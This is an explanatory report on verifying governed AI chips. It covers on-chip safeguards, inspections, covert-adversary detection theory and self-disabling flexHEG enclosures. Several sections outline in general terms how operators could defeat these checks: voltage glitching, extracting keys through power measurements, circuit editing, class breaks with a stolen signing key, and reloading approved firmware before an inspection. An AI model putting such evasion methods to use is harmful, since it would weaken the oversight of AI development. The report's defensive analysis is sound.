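# Detecting tampering with governed AI chips through on-chip safeguards and inspections

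## What governed chips, tampering and inspections are

A governed AI chip is an AI processor whose location or use is subject to a rule, where someone other than its owner wants to check that the rule is followed. The rule might bar the chip from a country or cap the size of the AI models trained on it. To help with the checking, researchers have proposed on-chip safeguards, which are functions in the chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device) that would record what the chip does, report where it is, or limit what it can do. But the chip sits in its owner's building, where the owner can open, probe and alter it in private.

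Hardware attracts regulators because it is hard to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. A handful of companies also dominate chip production: NVIDIA in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML in fabrication machines.

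### Accelerators and data centers

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, much faster than an ordinary processor. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centers, also counts custom designs such as Google's TPUs. The accelerator sits on a circuit board. A server holds several accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a cluster is a set of racks networked to work on one model together.

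Meta wants hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work together at its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, and plans to have about a million there eventually, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. The first generation of equipment puts 36 GPUs in a rack and links two racks into a unit of 72, while the next fits all 72 into one rack. At 72 to a rack, a million GPUs would fill nearly 14,000 racks. One network joins the units in a building and another joins the buildings. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centers, so network suppliers are working on links between regions.

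According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Such capacity is usually given in "H100 equivalents". Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100 equivalent as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-center GPU. Because the unit measures computing power, an inspector cannot tell from it how many chips a site has.

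### Safeguards on the chip

Some safeguards ship with today's chips, while others have only been proposed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated each of twenty mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The ratings are based on published work, not on tests of chips.

*Signed firmware* carries a cryptographic signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The chip runs the firmware only if the signature is the maker's. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank CNAS, gives the example of Apple, which relies on similar protections to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone. A *hardware root of trust* is the part of the chip where this checking starts. It consists of keys that the manufacturer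 fuses into the silicon and circuitry that checks the first piece of firmware before it runs. Ansari reports that the H100 has both, but NVIDIA designed them for cloud computing, where customers who share a machine need protection from one another. They do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attacks.

*Remote attestation* builds on the root of trust. The checking party sends a fresh challenge, and the chip returns a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. NVIDIA offers this in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that checks GPUs daily or on demand. The service supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations; owners of the older H100 get monitoring without it. The chip's owner installs the software voluntarily and has little reason to falsify the results. Ansari rates attestation as still requiring research and development for the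 harder case, in which a state holds the chip and wants to falsify its response.

A *location check* limits how far away a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a challenge from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. That is far too coarse to find a building, but with servers in the right places it can rule out a country.

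Whether location checks are ready to use has become a political dispute. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method, judged it feasible and relatively cheap using software alone, and Ansari rates the software-only version as near-term. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates in an American bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to that association, but Congressman Bill Foster says its representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that NVIDIA has built software that estimates which country a chip is running in and has shown it privately to customers. NVIDIA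 had not released the tool by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The existence of this software doesn't establish whether it would work across a whole industry against owners who try to fool it.

*Activity logs* are records a chip keeps of its own work, such as the number of operations it has performed or periodic fingerprints of the model in training. An inspector can later compare them with what the owner declared. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but engineers put them there for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari judges them weak against an owner who wants to falsify them. Metering that a suspicious outsider could rely on still "requires R&D". One estimate Ansari cites is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four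 years to develop it, and that it would then take four more years for enough chips to have it.

*Time-limited licences* are signed permissions that expire after a date or a set amount of computation, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops. In a design from the research institute RAND that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that a paid licence unlocks, but Ansari classes licences enforced by the hardware itself as research and development.

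### Tampering

Tampering is any physical or digital change that makes a safeguard fail or report falsely. A smuggler who carries an unaltered chip across a border breaks export rules but does not tamper with the chip. It would be tampering to extract the chip's secret key and load it into another device, which then answers location checks from an approved country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel describe current location checks as weak because keys could be stolen. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, but have so far tried this only in small tests.

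Some tampering is purely digital. An owner may find a flaw in the signature check and load altered firmware, or falsify the logs before an inspector sees them. Ansari also lists physical methods. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment can corrupt a licence check. Measuring a chip's power consumption can reveal a key. A focused ion beam, an instrument found in specialised semiconductor laboratories, can cut and rewire individual circuits.

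Designers can respond to tampering in three ways, which writers often fail to distinguish. A *tamper-resistant* design is hard or slow to alter. For example, a thief who holds a bank card still cannot easily read out the key on its chip. With a *tamper-evident* design, alteration leaves a trace an inspector can find, as with the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A *tamper-responsive* device erases its secrets or disables itself when it senses an attack. Many shop payment terminals, for instance, wipe their keys when someone opens the case.

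One product can combine all of these. FlexHEG, a proposed design that Ansari discusses, would put a second processor in a protective enclosure around the accelerator's connections to the outside. If it detected an intrusion, it would wipe its secrets, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Its designers say that high physical security "could take several years". Policy papers often recommend "tamper-proof" chips, but Ansari distrusts the term because it makes a matter of degree sound like a yes-or-no property. How well a chip resists tampering depends on whether the attacker is a firm avoiding licence fees or a state with its own semiconductor laboratory.

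### Operators and verifiers

The *operator* is the company or state that holds the chips and has to show that it complies (technical papers often call it the "prover"). The *verifier* checks compliance and may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. Proposals for governed chips cover two settings, and the operator is a rather different opponent in each.

One setting is export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the restrictions. The operator is a foreign company that bought the chips, or a smuggler who poses as one. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers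 took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure is unknown because estimates rely on the schemes that investigators and journalists happened to uncover. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that diversion is insignificant.

The industry objected to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to secure chips with a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. One option is timed location checks. Another is a periodic on-site audit, according to the March 2026 text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In early December 2026, the bill won the last approval it needed from congressional leaders to go into the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the package.

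The other setting is an international agreement, where the operator may be a state. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examine how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit large training runs or large data centers. Such agreements are still proposals, at the conceptual or early negotiation stage according to Ansari. A state can put far more resources into an attack than most smugglers can, and it also decides whether to admit foreign inspectors.

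Verifiers also differ in what they do not know. A regulator looking for smuggled chips often does not know where they are, so a credible report of their location would already be a large gain. Treaty inspectors at a declared data center can see the chips but are unsure what the chips have been doing and whether the logs are true.

### Inspections

In an inspection, the verifier's staff visit the site where the chips are and compare what they find with what the operator declared. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors in a data center match each chip's identifier to the inventory, read the activity logs and check the hardware for evidence of tampering. Visits can follow a schedule, or inspectors can stay on site permanently. A treaty can also let a party that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

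Most precedents for inspecting chips come from arms control. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts tamper-evident seals, each with its own identifier, on containers of nuclear material, and its inspectors examine the seals when they visit.

Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, limited mainly by labour. That seems right for reading labels, but less so for finding an altered chip. The most demanding AI audit Ansari describes includes destructive tests on samples of hardware, and the researchers who proposed it say such an audit is not yet feasible. Counting chips can also fail to reveal smuggling. In one case that CNAS recounts, a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a data center there so that inspectors would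 see them in place, and then sent them on to China.

Inspections are also expensive for what they find. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed location checks did. He still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious signal. The comparison covers only diverted chips, so it does not show how to find a chip that someone has altered without moving it.

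### Withstanding an attack or revealing it

Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether a governed chip must withstand attack or only reveal it. O'Gara and colleagues say it is essential to have robust protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and list this among the open challenges. CNAS likewise holds that existing mechanisms need significant hardening before they can withstand such attackers. Ansari argues for a lower standard, modeled on nuclear safeguards, under which a state might succeed in attacking its own chips but the attack must leave evidence that someone can find later.

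Requiring only that tampering leave a trace makes the chipmaker's job easier but leaves more for everyone else to do. The trace is useful only if an inspector examines that chip, recognises the trace and reports it in time for a government to act. Some critics doubt this approach altogether and would not base an agreement on any evidence from a chip that the operator has held for months.

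## The case for detecting tampering instead of preventing it

The view that a chip need only reveal tampering starts from a premise that hardware security specialists generally accept, which is that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine both remote attestation and the checks on firmware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for checking rules on the training of large AI models, built on activity logs, signed firmware and remote attestation. Ideally the chips would report their logs remotely, and Shavit thinks this might deter most operators. But Shavit also accepts that an owner with enough physical access could defeat these safeguards, so the proposal includes inspectors.

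Inspections help because most hardware attacks physically damage the chip. Shavit argues that this damage would be nearly impossible to hide from someone who examines the chip afterwards, especially if it is in tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors also don't have to find every altered chip. A large training run uses many chips at once, so finding one that is damaged, or that still holds an accurate log of the forbidden training, is enough to expose the whole run.

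The firmware creates the logs by briefly freezing the chip at random moments, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from its memory, and storing a hash of them, a short fingerprint that in practice only those weights could produce. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. For every fingerprint an inspector finds, the operator must supply a record of a training run that would have produced those weights. An operator who breaks the rules can therefore either leave the logging on and try to explain the fingerprints, or disable it and hope that nobody examines those chips. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

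CNAS (2024) also recommended going in stages in its January report on on-chip governance. It called tamper-evident chips a "promising and relatively feasible next step" that could be secure enough in some cases. In its view, how secure a chip has to be depends on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

### An opponent who must stay hidden

Shavit assumes that the operator is a covert adversary, meaning that it may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The idea comes from a cryptography paper, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), which studied parties who compute something together, such as the result of an auction, without showing each other their private data. Cryptographers had mostly planned for either semi-honest parties, which follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the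 messages they receive, or malicious parties, which will do anything. Protection against semi-honest parties took little computation but was weak, while protection against malicious ones was usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall in between, because they would cheat, but not if they risked the embarrassment of being caught.

Their definition allows cheating to succeed but requires a minimum chance of catching it, set by a *deterrence factor* ε that is greater than 0 and at most 1. If an opponent follows a strategy that would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε*p*. This guarantee holds against any opponent, including one that doesn't mind being caught. The opponent's psychology matters only when judging whether a particular ε is high enough to deter it.

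Accepting some risk of successful cheating makes the procedure much cheaper. In Aumann and Lindell's own protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the same computation, and the other opens all but one at random to check them. The two then use the copy that remains. If there are ℓ copies and the cheat has corrupted one, it escapes only when that copy stays closed, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. A second safeguard splits each piece of input into *m* random shares, and together they give

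ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

With three copies and three shares, the chance of catching a cheat (ε) is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 9/10. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) accepts a 1/4 chance and uses roughly twice the resources of the unprotected procedure.

Random chip inspections work the same way, since the operator has to prepare all its chips before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. Shavit adds that verifiers could keep some of their tests of training records secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Repeated inspections also make a continuing violation harder to hide. If each round has an independent chance *q* of exposing the violation, the operator avoids detection for *n* rounds with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Even if *q* is only 1/4, the operator has about a 10 percent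 chance of getting through eight rounds.

The analogy is imperfect. A cryptographer who opens a corrupted copy can tell from the mathematics that it is corrupt, but an inspector can examine an altered chip and miss the alteration. A cheater may also keep what it gained. Under the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a party that gets caught learns nothing, and they compare the weaker versions to letting a bank robber keep the money. AI training is closer to the weaker versions, because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after it ends cannot take back the model, which Shavit acknowledges its owner can copy undetectably. Aumann and Lindell also concede that opponents weigh the risk of exposure against the gain, so a detection rate that deters a company may not deter a state.

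*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original covert model, an honest party who detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. Cryptographers added a way to prove it in 2012. A treaty verifier would need similar proof to convince other governments, and a visibly damaged chip is probably better evidence than an inconsistency in its logs.

### Companies, criminals and states

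Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on who is attacking, and Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of the safeguards, for instance by changing poorly protected firmware or disguising one kind of work as another. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with these attacks if chipmakers enforce them properly.

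The second tier consists of well-resourced non-state groups in countries that leave them alone. They can buy the equipment for power-measurement and voltage attacks. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips this way rather than large numbers of them. The third tier consists of states, which have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring, edit its circuits and reconstruct its design.

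Ansari uses the tiers to set a lower standard for states. Tampering should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, but a state's tampering need only be detectable. The evidence might come from inspections, from cutting chips open to examine their layers, or from discrepancies in a chip registry. This lower standard requires that someone can inspect the state's chips, and export controls usually don't provide that access. Under export controls the tiers can also overlap, since a smuggler may deliver chips to a buyer backed by a state laboratory.

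The case for detecting tampering had qualified support at a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, hosted by the safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to the meeting's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), layered defences with tamper detection could make covert attacks harder. But if a state controls the data center, statements produced by the chips themselves would probably not be enough without outside measurements.

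### Laboratory attacks on thousands of chips

Ansari's second reason for not demanding more is that laboratory attacks do not scale. Editing circuits is slow and delicate, and an attacker has to repeat it on each chip. A state could edit a few chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable attacker to edit or probe thousands individually.

Large-scale training would need many chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes for a rough calculation that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one laboratory bench could alter one chip a day without ruining it. To alter 10,000 chips in 100 days, a state would need 100 benches, each with skilled staff. It would also have to take the chips out of their servers and put them back, and an inspector might later find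 marks on any of them.

A hundred benches would be very expensive, but a large state could perhaps afford them. Ansari gives no cost or time per chip, so the claim that the attack is implausible is a judgement. The claim is also weaker for small violations. Someone disguising the location of a few hundred smuggled chips would only have to alter those chips, and at the same hypothetical rate ten benches would finish in weeks.

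### When one attack works on every chip

The scaling argument covers only attacks that someone has to carry out chip by chip, which excludes a *class break*, a successful attack that the attacker can repeat with little effort on every chip of the same design. For example, every chip of a given model accepts firmware that carries the chipmaker's signature, so a thief with the signing key could write firmware that falsifies the logs, sign it and send it to a whole data center over the network. A flaw in the signature check could allow the same attack without the key. Neither attack requires opening a chip, so an inspector who looks for damaged packaging or altered circuits would find none.

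The most serious weakness in the case for detection is that an attack might leave no trace that inspectors know how to find. Such an attack would defeat both of the verifier's supposed advantages. With *q* at zero, inspecting more chips or adding more rounds would make no difference. The expense of laboratory work would also no longer offer protection, because a state might destroy a handful of chips while looking for a flaw, then exploit the flaw through software on chips it has never opened. If it can get spare chips, it can do the research and rehearse the attack where inspectors never go.

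Such failures have precedents. Ansari recounts how researchers found one vulnerability after another in SGX, an Intel feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of the computer. These included Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. SGX had these flaws even though Intel designed it for security, so a governed chip could well have similar ones.

Shavit says only that most hardware attacks do visible damage. O'Gara and colleagues ask for protection against non-intrusive attacks as well as physical ones. For instance, power measurements may reveal a chip's key without leaving a mark. Someone with the key could fake the chip's location checks and, as Shavit warns, its logs.

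*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each of which checks separately that the chip still has permission to run. The reason is that sophisticated physical attacks might defeat a firmware-based safeguard at a single point of failure. With many blocks, an attacker who disables one by editing its circuits still has to disable the others. This looks like a good defence against circuit editing, but it may be much weaker against a class break, since blocks that share a design would also share its flaws. Ansari also doubts that each block, at about 40,000 transistors, has enough room for proper defences against voltage disturbances and outside measurement.

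A state could also corrupt the chips before anyone installs them. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than laboratory attacks, because a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging would spread to an entire production run. Shavit leaves supply-chain attacks largely out of scope, but raises the related possibility that a chipmaker and an operator collude on firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logging. A Chinese inspector checking NVIDIA chips in an American data center would have more reason to fear this than an American regulator checking the same chips in a foreign data center, who has fairly little.

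### Separate keys, outside records and firmware checks

One defense against the class break is to give each chip its own secret key, fused in at manufacture. A thief would then have to extract 10,000 keys to impersonate 10,000 chips, which restores the scaling argument, at least while extraction remains slow. Inspectors can also ask to see the chip whose key is in use and compare its serial number with their list, so an operator who has sold the chip and kept the key risks being caught.

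Separate keys don't address the risk from the chipmaker's signing key, which every chip is built to accept, or from a flaw in firmware that all the chips run. An attacker who controls the firmware may be able to make each chip sign false statements with its own genuine key, without learning the key.

A second reply is to compare the logs with records made elsewhere. In one version of Shavit's system, the chip signs each fingerprint, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. This prevents the operator from rewriting old logs after learning which chips the inspectors have chosen. But if the firmware was already compromised when it made the log, the server receives a false fingerprint.

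To catch false logs, the verifier needs a record that the chip did not produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. To escape detection, false logs would have to match a record of traffic that the chips' firmware cannot alter. Power meters provide a cruder check. They could show, for example, that supposedly idle chips drew as much electricity as chips at full load.

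Outside records seem to be the best of the replies, but they weaken the case for safeguards on the chip. If taps and meters can show what a data center did, it is less clear why the chip's own logs are needed. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines taps with repeat runs of the declared work, on computers that the operator and the verifier each supply. The paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* states its conclusion in its title. Defenders of on-chip logs can answer that two records are harder to falsify consistently than one, which is true as long as a single attack cannot corrupt both. Taps also don't help a regulator find smuggled chips, because the regulator doesn't know where to install them.

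The third reply is to inspect the firmware along with the packaging. A stolen signing key produces valid signatures, so the inspector would have to compare the firmware itself with the approved version. But the operator might reinstall the approved version just before the visit. Shavit foresees a milder form of this, in which the operator runs old firmware that lacks logging and updates it shortly before an inspection. The suggested remedies are to block returns to older versions and to require attestation well before the visit. These should work against an ordinary operator, but after a class break the early attestation may be false too.

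Surprise inspections give operators less time to hide tampering. Baker recommends short notice and random timing, and reports that the IAEA's stronger agreements require states to admit inspectors within two hours for some visits, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours may be too short to repair thousands of damaged chips, but it might be plenty to reload their firmware if the operator has prepared.

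Baker's scheme supplements inspections with video surveillance of data centers, storage sites and shipments, and with interviews and tips from people who work there. Cameras can record someone removing a server, but they are unlikely to show an attack that arrives over the network. Interviews and tips might reveal such an attack, because it needs people to find the flaw, install the altered firmware and run the forbidden training, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective.

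Baker tentatively judges the whole scheme "highly reliable", partly because the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. But those systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and a weaker predecessor repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. The scheme also calls for inspectors to confirm that sampled chips are unaltered, and Baker says secure and affordable ways to check such hardware still need to be developed.

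Shavit suggests that chipmakers publish the design of the root of trust so that suspicious verifiers can check it for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one such design, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for flaws, but they can't tell from it whether the factory built what it specifies. To check that, they would have to take sample chips apart and compare the circuits with the design.

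## The case for chips that stop working when attacked

Some researchers doubt that, in the worst cases, inspectors would find tampering in time, so they want chips to stop working when attacked. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo seeking funders and engineers for such a design, argues that penalties after the fact may be pointless if a violation causes a catastrophe. Under its standard, nobody should be able to get around the chip's rules, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the chip permanently unusable.

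A smuggled chip may spend its working life in a building that inspectors don't know about, so they would never see a broken seal on it. Under a treaty, a state may admit inspectors for years and then expel them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a state that openly breaks its commitments an overt adversary. They argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify how an operator has used its chips, but that guaranteeing a promise about future use requires chips that disable themselves when attacked. Otherwise a state could keep its promise until it had enough chips, then openly remove the safeguards.

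A response built into the chip also needs no political decision. Governments may argue for months about what to do after they find a violation, but a chip with a breached enclosure would already have stopped working. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect this to help where deterrence fails, for example against terrorists who don't care about punishment or states powerful enough to resist it.

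### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal of this kind is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it.

The design starts with a *guarantee processor*, a small second processor between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, sign statements about them, and block work that breaks a rule. Its designers would publish its design, as Shavit suggests for the root of trust.

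Guarantee processors could, for example, cap the computation that goes into one AI model by halting the work once it reached a set number of operations. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor keeps a list of how many operations each accelerator has contributed to the data it holds. It sends the list along with any data it passes on, and the receiving processor keeps the higher figure for each accelerator. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. Adding the totals would give 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

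A *secure enclosure* surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Cooling is a problem because one NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure could let air through a metallised foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or pass heat from a sealed liquid loop to another loop outside. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but an attacker who opened it would reach every chip inside. Repairs would also be harder because technicians could not simply open it to replace a failed part.

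The enclosure has to sense an intrusion. One method runs a mesh of fine conductors through its walls, where drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical resistance. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps them running when someone unplugs the chip. Another method measures how radio waves behave inside the enclosure, but the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes.

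When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that signs its statements. It can then no longer produce valid statements, but the accelerator may still work. Erasure is therefore enough if the operator has to keep producing valid statements, but an operator that has stopped pretending to comply might simply keep using the chip.

The designers offer *permanent disabling* as an option for that case. A chipmaker could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator. These are tiny links that start open and close permanently when a high voltage reaches them, and the chip's circuits would be designed to fail once they close. Existing chips could instead get capacitors that discharge into critical circuits. A more experimental method would burn the chip with nanothermite, a material that reacts at intense heat. The response circuit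 is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

These safeguards respond to physical intrusion, so they would not be triggered by a class break (one exploit that works on every chip of the same design) through the guarantee processor's firmware. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state openly leaving a treaty might assign thousands of experts to finding one. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and considers the overhead of passing all the chip's traffic through it an open question. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other accelerators would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity.

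### Licences that run out

A time-limited licence stops a chip even if nobody touches it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* compares it to a dead man's switch, the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in a shielded building at an unknown location with no internet connection, but a chip that needs regular permission to keep running will still stop when its permission runs out.

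In that design, each of the chip's security blocks generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and at zero the block shuts off the part of the chip it controls. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An old licence cannot be reused because each request carries a new number. An attacker would gain nothing by reading the key stored in the block, because it is the public key.

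FlexHEG could use licences to force firmware updates. Each licence would specify the oldest firmware version allowed, and the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if the operator had not updated or had gone too long without a licence. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval between updates. With that interval, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months, or keep its chips running for that long after expelling inspectors. Shorter licences reduce this delay but are more trouble for honest operators. If the chip counts its own cycles instead of reading a clock, an operator could also save up permitted use by leaving the chip idle.

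Licences alone give limited protection against smuggling. The exchange of numbers and signatures that renews a licence doesn't show where the chip is, and the owner can relay the messages through any channel. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company could therefore have kept renewing the licences after sending the chips to China. To know which renewals to refuse, the authoriser needs a location check, an inspection or a tip.

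Licences also don't remove politics altogether, because the authoriser might come under pressure to renew them. But with licences, a violator's chips stop unless someone agrees to renew, whereas without them governments have to agree to act against the violator.

### Accidents and sabotage

A chip that can destroy itself may do so by mistake. The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo suggests a circuit that ignites the nanothermite when it loses power. An attacker then couldn't disable the self-destruct mechanism by draining the battery, but a battery failure in a warehouse would also destroy the chip. To prevent this, the memo proposes supplying power during shipment, as is done for refrigerated goods.

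Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reply that the rate of accidental triggering depends on how engineers calibrate the sensors. They call for thorough testing but give no measured rate. Operators would presumably accept a device more easily if it only erased its keys, since an accidental trigger would then require an investigation and perhaps a new key, but wouldn't destroy the accelerator.

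Licensing creates another danger because the keys used to issue licences control every chip. An attacker who destroyed all copies of the keys would stop the chips permanently, and one who stole them could license any chip forever. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions are sensible, though each backup is another copy that a thief could try to steal. Licences that last for days would allow time to repair a broken connection or bring in new licences on a storage device.

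### Power over other countries' chips

Whoever issues the licenses can stop chips that others own. If only the American government could renew them, a data center in another country would need that government's continued approval to keep its chips running.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China. NVIDIA denied that the chips had any backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that NVIDIA's chips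 do not have kill switches and should not have them, because they would give hackers and hostile states a way in.

CSIS compares the dispute to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have given the American government access to users' keys. Foreign firms responded by marketing alternatives on privacy and sovereignty grounds. The H20 case is weaker evidence of lost trust than the comparison suggests, since the Chinese government also wants to promote its own chipmakers and had reason to publicise the allegation. But it shows that a government may object to a remote off-switch before anyone has proved that one exists. American legislators have been cautious too. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, required location checks but left the question of slowing chips to a later study, and CSIS reports that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory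 kill switches.

FlexHEG's designers can answer that nobody can trigger the enclosure's response remotely. This doesn't answer the objection to licences, since refusing to renew one is a way of switching off a chip remotely. For licences, they propose sharing this power by requiring signatures from *k* of *n* parties for each update or licence, so that blocking a renewal takes *n* − *k* + 1 parties. If three of five governments must sign, three would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five must sign, any one of them could stop everyone's chips. Lowering *k* protects owners from a hostile shutdown, but also makes it easier for a violator's allies to keep its chips running.

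Petrie and colleagues also suggested in 2024 letting owners always return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. That would stop governments from using compulsory updates to impose ever tighter controls. But Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if someone found a security flaw in this permanent version, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Slow deployment and weak early versions

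Even if governments agreed on all this, most of the world's chips would lack the hardware for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into all the leading accelerators might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

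Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers, and think deployment could take two to four years if integration is straightforward. But an attacker might find it easier to separate the card from the accelerator. Changing only the firmware would be faster still, but would rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

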